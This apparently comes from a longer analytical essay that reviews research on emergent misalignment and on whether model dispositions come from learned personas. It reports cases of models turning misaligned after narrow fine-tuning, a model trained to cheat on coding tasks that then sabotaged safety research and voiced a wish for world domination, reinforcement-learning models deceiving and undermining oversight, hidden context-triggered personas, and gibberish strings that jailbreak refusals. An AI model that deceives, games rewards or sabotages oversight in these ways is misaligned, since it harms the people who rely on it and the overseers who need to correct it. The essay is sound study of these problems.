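*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, provides the best evidence from inside a model. The researchers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, then used a sparse autoencoder to find which features had become more active. One of them, which they named "toxic persona", is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Fine-tuning on about 200 good examples also removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. That would be surprising if the model had learned new malicious goals from scratch, but less so if training had shifted it toward a type of character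 it could already portray.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival account that doesn't involve characters, attributing the effect to narrow fine-tuning eroding a model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this in their open models, since those that were best aligned at the start deteriorated most. But Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. Loss of safety training can't explain that result, though fine-tuning could still have eroded the model's general good behavior as an assistant.

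The timing of misalignment is a problem for a literal reading of Bayes' rule. In the worked example, the chance of a flaw and the chance of a dangerous answer rise together. But the open models that became misaligned had, on average, acquired 93% of the coding skill before Schreiber and Goldstein could detect misalignment, so stopping training early often avoided it. Their test for statistically significant differences may have missed small early changes, but the models had nearly mastered the coding task before their other answers changed much.

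Some critics also object that the theory could have explained the opposite result. Careless programmers far outnumber malicious ones, so if both were equally likely to leave an unflagged flaw, the odds would stay at four to one in favor of carelessness, and the theory would predict a sloppy but harmless Assistant. Its defenders answer that the flaws in this dataset are blatant, often in the few lines a user asked the model to fill in. That is plausible, but nobody measured how strongly such flaws indicate malice before running the experiment.

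Later experiments by Betley and colleagues leave less room for this sort of adjustment. A model trained to use outdated names for birds sometimes answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favorite composer, among about 3,000 ordinary ones. The 90 answers had a distinctive format, and when a prompt asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers. The 90 answers were linked more by the person they described than by topic, and the model generalized to that person.

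### When the request explains the flaw

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure answers, but changed the requests to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models showed no broad misalignment on the usual questions, as expected from the worked example. Anthropic similarly reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks made it sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but that these effects disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

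Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to math problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would learn both habits. But when they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and then removed it after training, the model often answered in English while still using capitals. They also found that putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before insecure code in the training data greatly reduced the resulting misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, misalignment in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to 3%.

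Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes the unwanted behavior less surprising, so training has less to correct. This explanation does not require characters. Training adjusts the weights according to the error in the model's prediction, and any prompt that already makes Spanish likely leaves only a small error. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper by Wichers and colleagues with the same main title, reports that the prompts eliciting a behavior most strongly before training also protect best against it afterwards. Both this explanation and the character-based one predict that result.

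Another of Tan and colleagues' experiments is more useful for separating them. They first trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer in Spanish after "You are Bob" and in capitals after "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers that were in both Spanish and capitals, all with the prompt "You are Bob". The prompt protected the model against picking up the Spanish habit about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish did. What the model had learned about an invented character therefore influenced which habit it picked up next. "You are Alice" gave weaker protection against capitals, and the researchers don't know why.

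Tan and colleagues' dataset of unusual tastes fits the theory less well. Training a model to express a liking for things such as out-of-tune recorder solos also made it somewhat misaligned, and the "malicious, evil" prompt reduced the effect. Such tastes are hardly evidence of malice. They propose that the model treated them as such, but have no independent evidence for this.

Training on insecure code can affect a model's behavior even when the request explains why the code is wanted. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code requested for teaching and asked them ordinary questions with a similar note saying the material was for a class. The note raised the rate of misaligned answers from near zero to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. In the worked example, the explained flaw changes nothing, so a model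 that follows Bayes' rule exactly should also behave well in a classroom setting.

### Dry economics answers

Training data that few people would object to can cause the same kind of generalization as malicious code. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. In one version the answers leaned right, favoring free markets and low public spending, and in another they leaned left. All the answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. The models' answers then shifted in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and even vacation plans. Answers to questions with no political slant, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed, and scores on school math problems stayed within a percentage point of the original model's.

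When the researchers asked open questions of the form "What do you think about" a particular group, 28% of the right-leaning model's answers contained extreme views, compared with none of the original model's. They call the phenomenon ideological generalization. It also appeared with data that a business might use. Workplace advice emphasizing diversity, equity and inclusion moved the model left about 90% as much as the left-leaning economics answers did.

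According to Graham and colleagues, the models' answers suggest particular characters more than a general shift along a political scale. A model trained on snobbish answers about classical music gave a hostile answer about transgender people but moved left on the environment, as an opinionated professor might. The right-leaning economics model was receptive to racial pseudoscience written in academic language but resisted conspiracy theories. The researchers don't yet know the mechanism.

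Two of their results fit poorly with the idea that the model had adopted a right-wing character. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right-leaning model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts that invited hard-right views and from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts that invited hard-left views. A general loss of restraint would explain this better than a right-wing character would. The right-trained models also preferred to turn right at a fork in the road and to stir clockwise. Conservatives have no known preference for right turns, so this looks like an association with the word "right".

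The researchers also put five of the training examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. This reproduced most of the shift on economics but much less of it on other subjects. Under the persona theory, examples in a prompt and examples in training are both evidence about the Assistant, so the smaller shift on other subjects needs explaining. Part of the explanation may be that five examples are weaker evidence than 200.

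### Knowing a villain without acting like one

These experiments support the claim that what a model has learned about characters affects how its dispositions spread, but they don't show that a disposition is knowledge of how a character acts. A well-behaved chat model can write a convincing poisoner for a detective story, including what he would say to his victim and when he would lie, yet it doesn't try to harm its users. Knowledge of how a character acts is therefore not enough to give a model that character's dispositions.

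The same is true of virtues. A model may know exactly how a scrupulous pharmacist would talk to a customer and still leave out the warning about aspirin. So a disposition needs something else, which determines which of the characters a model knows will do the talking. *R²A* (2026) expresses this by splitting behavior into the selection of a persona and its realization. In simplified form,

P(answer | situation) = Σ P(character | situation) × P(answer | situation, character)

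where the sum runs over all the characters. *R²A* presents this as a description of behavior and does not require the network to have separate modules for the two factors.

Suppose a network can portray a careful pharmacist, who mentions aspirin 80% of the time, and a brisk clerk, who mentions it 10% of the time. If the network selects the pharmacist in 90% of conversations and the clerk in the rest, it mentions aspirin in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73% of them. If it selects the clerk in 90% instead, it mentions aspirin in 17%. Both versions of the network have the same knowledge of the two characters and differ only in how often they select each one.

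A single moderately careless character who warned 17% of the time would produce the same overall rate, but a longer conversation could reveal the difference. In the version that usually selects the clerk, a first warning raises the probability that the pharmacist is speaking from 10% to 47%, which raises the chance of a second warning from 17% to 43%. If the single character decides independently each time whether to warn, the chance of a second warning stays at 17%.

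Pretraining provides some evidence that learning about a character is not enough to make a model act like it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models whose training data included text about a desired persona from the start. At the end of pretraining, one of them scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, while an ordinarily trained model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the advantage appeared only after post-training. The paper concludes that pretraining can give a persona the desired values but that post-training must turn them into behavior. As with the models that read about affordable cheese, the earlier text may have mattered mainly because it changed what the models learned from later examples.

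### What selects the character?

A defender of the theory can answer that the selection is also knowledge. The model knows how a poisoner acts, but it also knows that the Assistant isn't one, so it continues the Assistant's lines as the Assistant would, just as it would continue a speech by Barack Obama in Obama's style. On this account, a kind model and a cruel one share a general tendency to continue a text as its speaker would, and differ only in what they have learned about the speaker.

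This is the best version of the view, but it can't explain every disposition as knowledge. Ryle's regress showed that something has to apply stored facts without consulting further ones, so the tendency to speak as the Assistant has to be a tendency that isn't itself knowledge.

Post-training may teach a model that the Assistant is careful, or it may only make careful words more likely in the Assistant's lines, without the model learning any description of the Assistant. A model that knows the Assistant is careful should be able to use that knowledge elsewhere, for example to predict what the Assistant would do in a new situation or to portray it in a story. Its predictions should also depend on what a prompt means, becoming less confident after evidence that the Assistant is careless.

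By these standards, the evidence for knowledge is mixed. GLM-4.5-Air still recited the Charter while choosing the cheapest crew, and models were poor at predicting their own behavior. But the largest Qwen3 model came to report its trained preferences accurately, using some of the same weights that produced its choices.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the selection can depend on wording more than on meaning. They repeated the training on Hitler's biography with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In seven of the ten models, the false identity appeared in at most 1% of answers without the instruction and in almost all answers with it. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the identity back at substantial rates, which varied a good deal between training runs. Someone who knew that the character was a role to take on request would not take it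 on when told never to do so. The instruction worked more like a key in a key-value association, with the familiar words triggering the identity despite the "never".

In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training recipes were for fish dishes and contained poison, while the others were harmless. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional personas" for this kind of behavior. The result doesn't refute the persona theory, which allows the Assistant to vary with context. But few people, real or fictional, become malicious only when fishing comes up, and if every such trigger counts as another character, the theory no longer rules much out.

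A defender could also say that the relevant knowledge is whatever in the network makes the Assistant's conduct predictable, rather than the model's explicit statements about the Assistant. Similarly, if a novelist described a character as generous but wrote him as mean in every scene, readers would judge him by the scenes. But on this definition every disposition is knowledge, even one that only makes the word "sorry" more likely.

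Ryle offers another way to understand the claim. *What you know when you know how someone behaves* describes him as rejecting two accounts of how people understand each other, one close to the modern view that they apply a theory of the mind and the other close to the view that they simulate the other person. If knowing how someone behaves is instead an ability to follow and anticipate what they do, then a model's knowledge of the Assistant is know-how. The persona theory would then explain a disposition by a skill at portraying someone plus a tendency to use it, without needing stored facts.

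### Behavior that no character explains

Anthropic raises two doubts about its theory. Post-training might give a model goals beyond those of the characters it portrays, and longer post-training might make future models less like characters.

These doubts are based on the fact that reward alone can produce goal-directed behavior in a network that has never read about a character. Programs have learned to play chess and Go far better than people without seeing any human games. Proponents of the theory reply that a language model can already portray people who pursue goals before post-training, and that training tends to reuse what a network can do. Most post-training also consists of conversations in which the desired answers are those that a helpful person would give. This reply becomes weaker as developers reward models for long technical tasks in which no person's way of working is the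 obvious one to imitate.

Wang and colleagues found that models can take on a character even when reinforcement learning gives them only scores and no sample answers. They rewarded versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad advice or insecure code. The models became broadly misaligned and sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues infer that such a character is easy to reach because the model can already represent it. However, when models learned to cheat on real coding tasks, the same researchers found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. Anthropic did find broad misalignment after training Claude to cheat.

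A model could also behave deceptively without portraying anyone who deceives. Suppose it can portray one character who knows about events up to 2025 and another who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers reward it for answering well in general but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray a liar, or it might learn to switch to the ignorant character whenever the Olympics come up. That character would sincerely deny knowing about them, so the deception would lie in the switch. This thought experiment shows that a model's choice of character can serve a purpose that no character has. Asking the Assistant about its honesty wouldn't reveal this kind of deception.

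A test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that a post-trained model's preferences affect more than the Assistant's lines. In the test, a user says that a coin flip will decide between two tasks, a harmless question about dice for heads or a program for poisoning a city's water supply for tails. The user's message breaks off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the base model gave both results about equal probability in most versions of the test. Because the user was speaking, knowledge of the Assistant's character alone would not explain why the model favored heads.

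Proponents suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or that the model has learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Either could be true, but in both cases post-training has created a tendency that applies no matter which character is speaking, and such a tendency isn't knowledge about the Assistant.

Models also make mistakes that people seldom make, which are hard to explain on this view. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologized and reversed itself. Certain nonsense strings, found by automated search, can make a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Proponents generally reply that the network is still trying to portray the Assistant but does it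 badly, like an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so can't write a competent chemist.

That reply is convincing for the arithmetic, where the model may lack a skill that the character is supposed to have, but less so for the nonsense strings. Nothing about the Assistant's character would make it more compliant after reading gibberish, and the model can refuse, since it does so without the string. Refusal must therefore depend partly on something in the network that an input can disrupt without giving the model any information about who the Assistant is.
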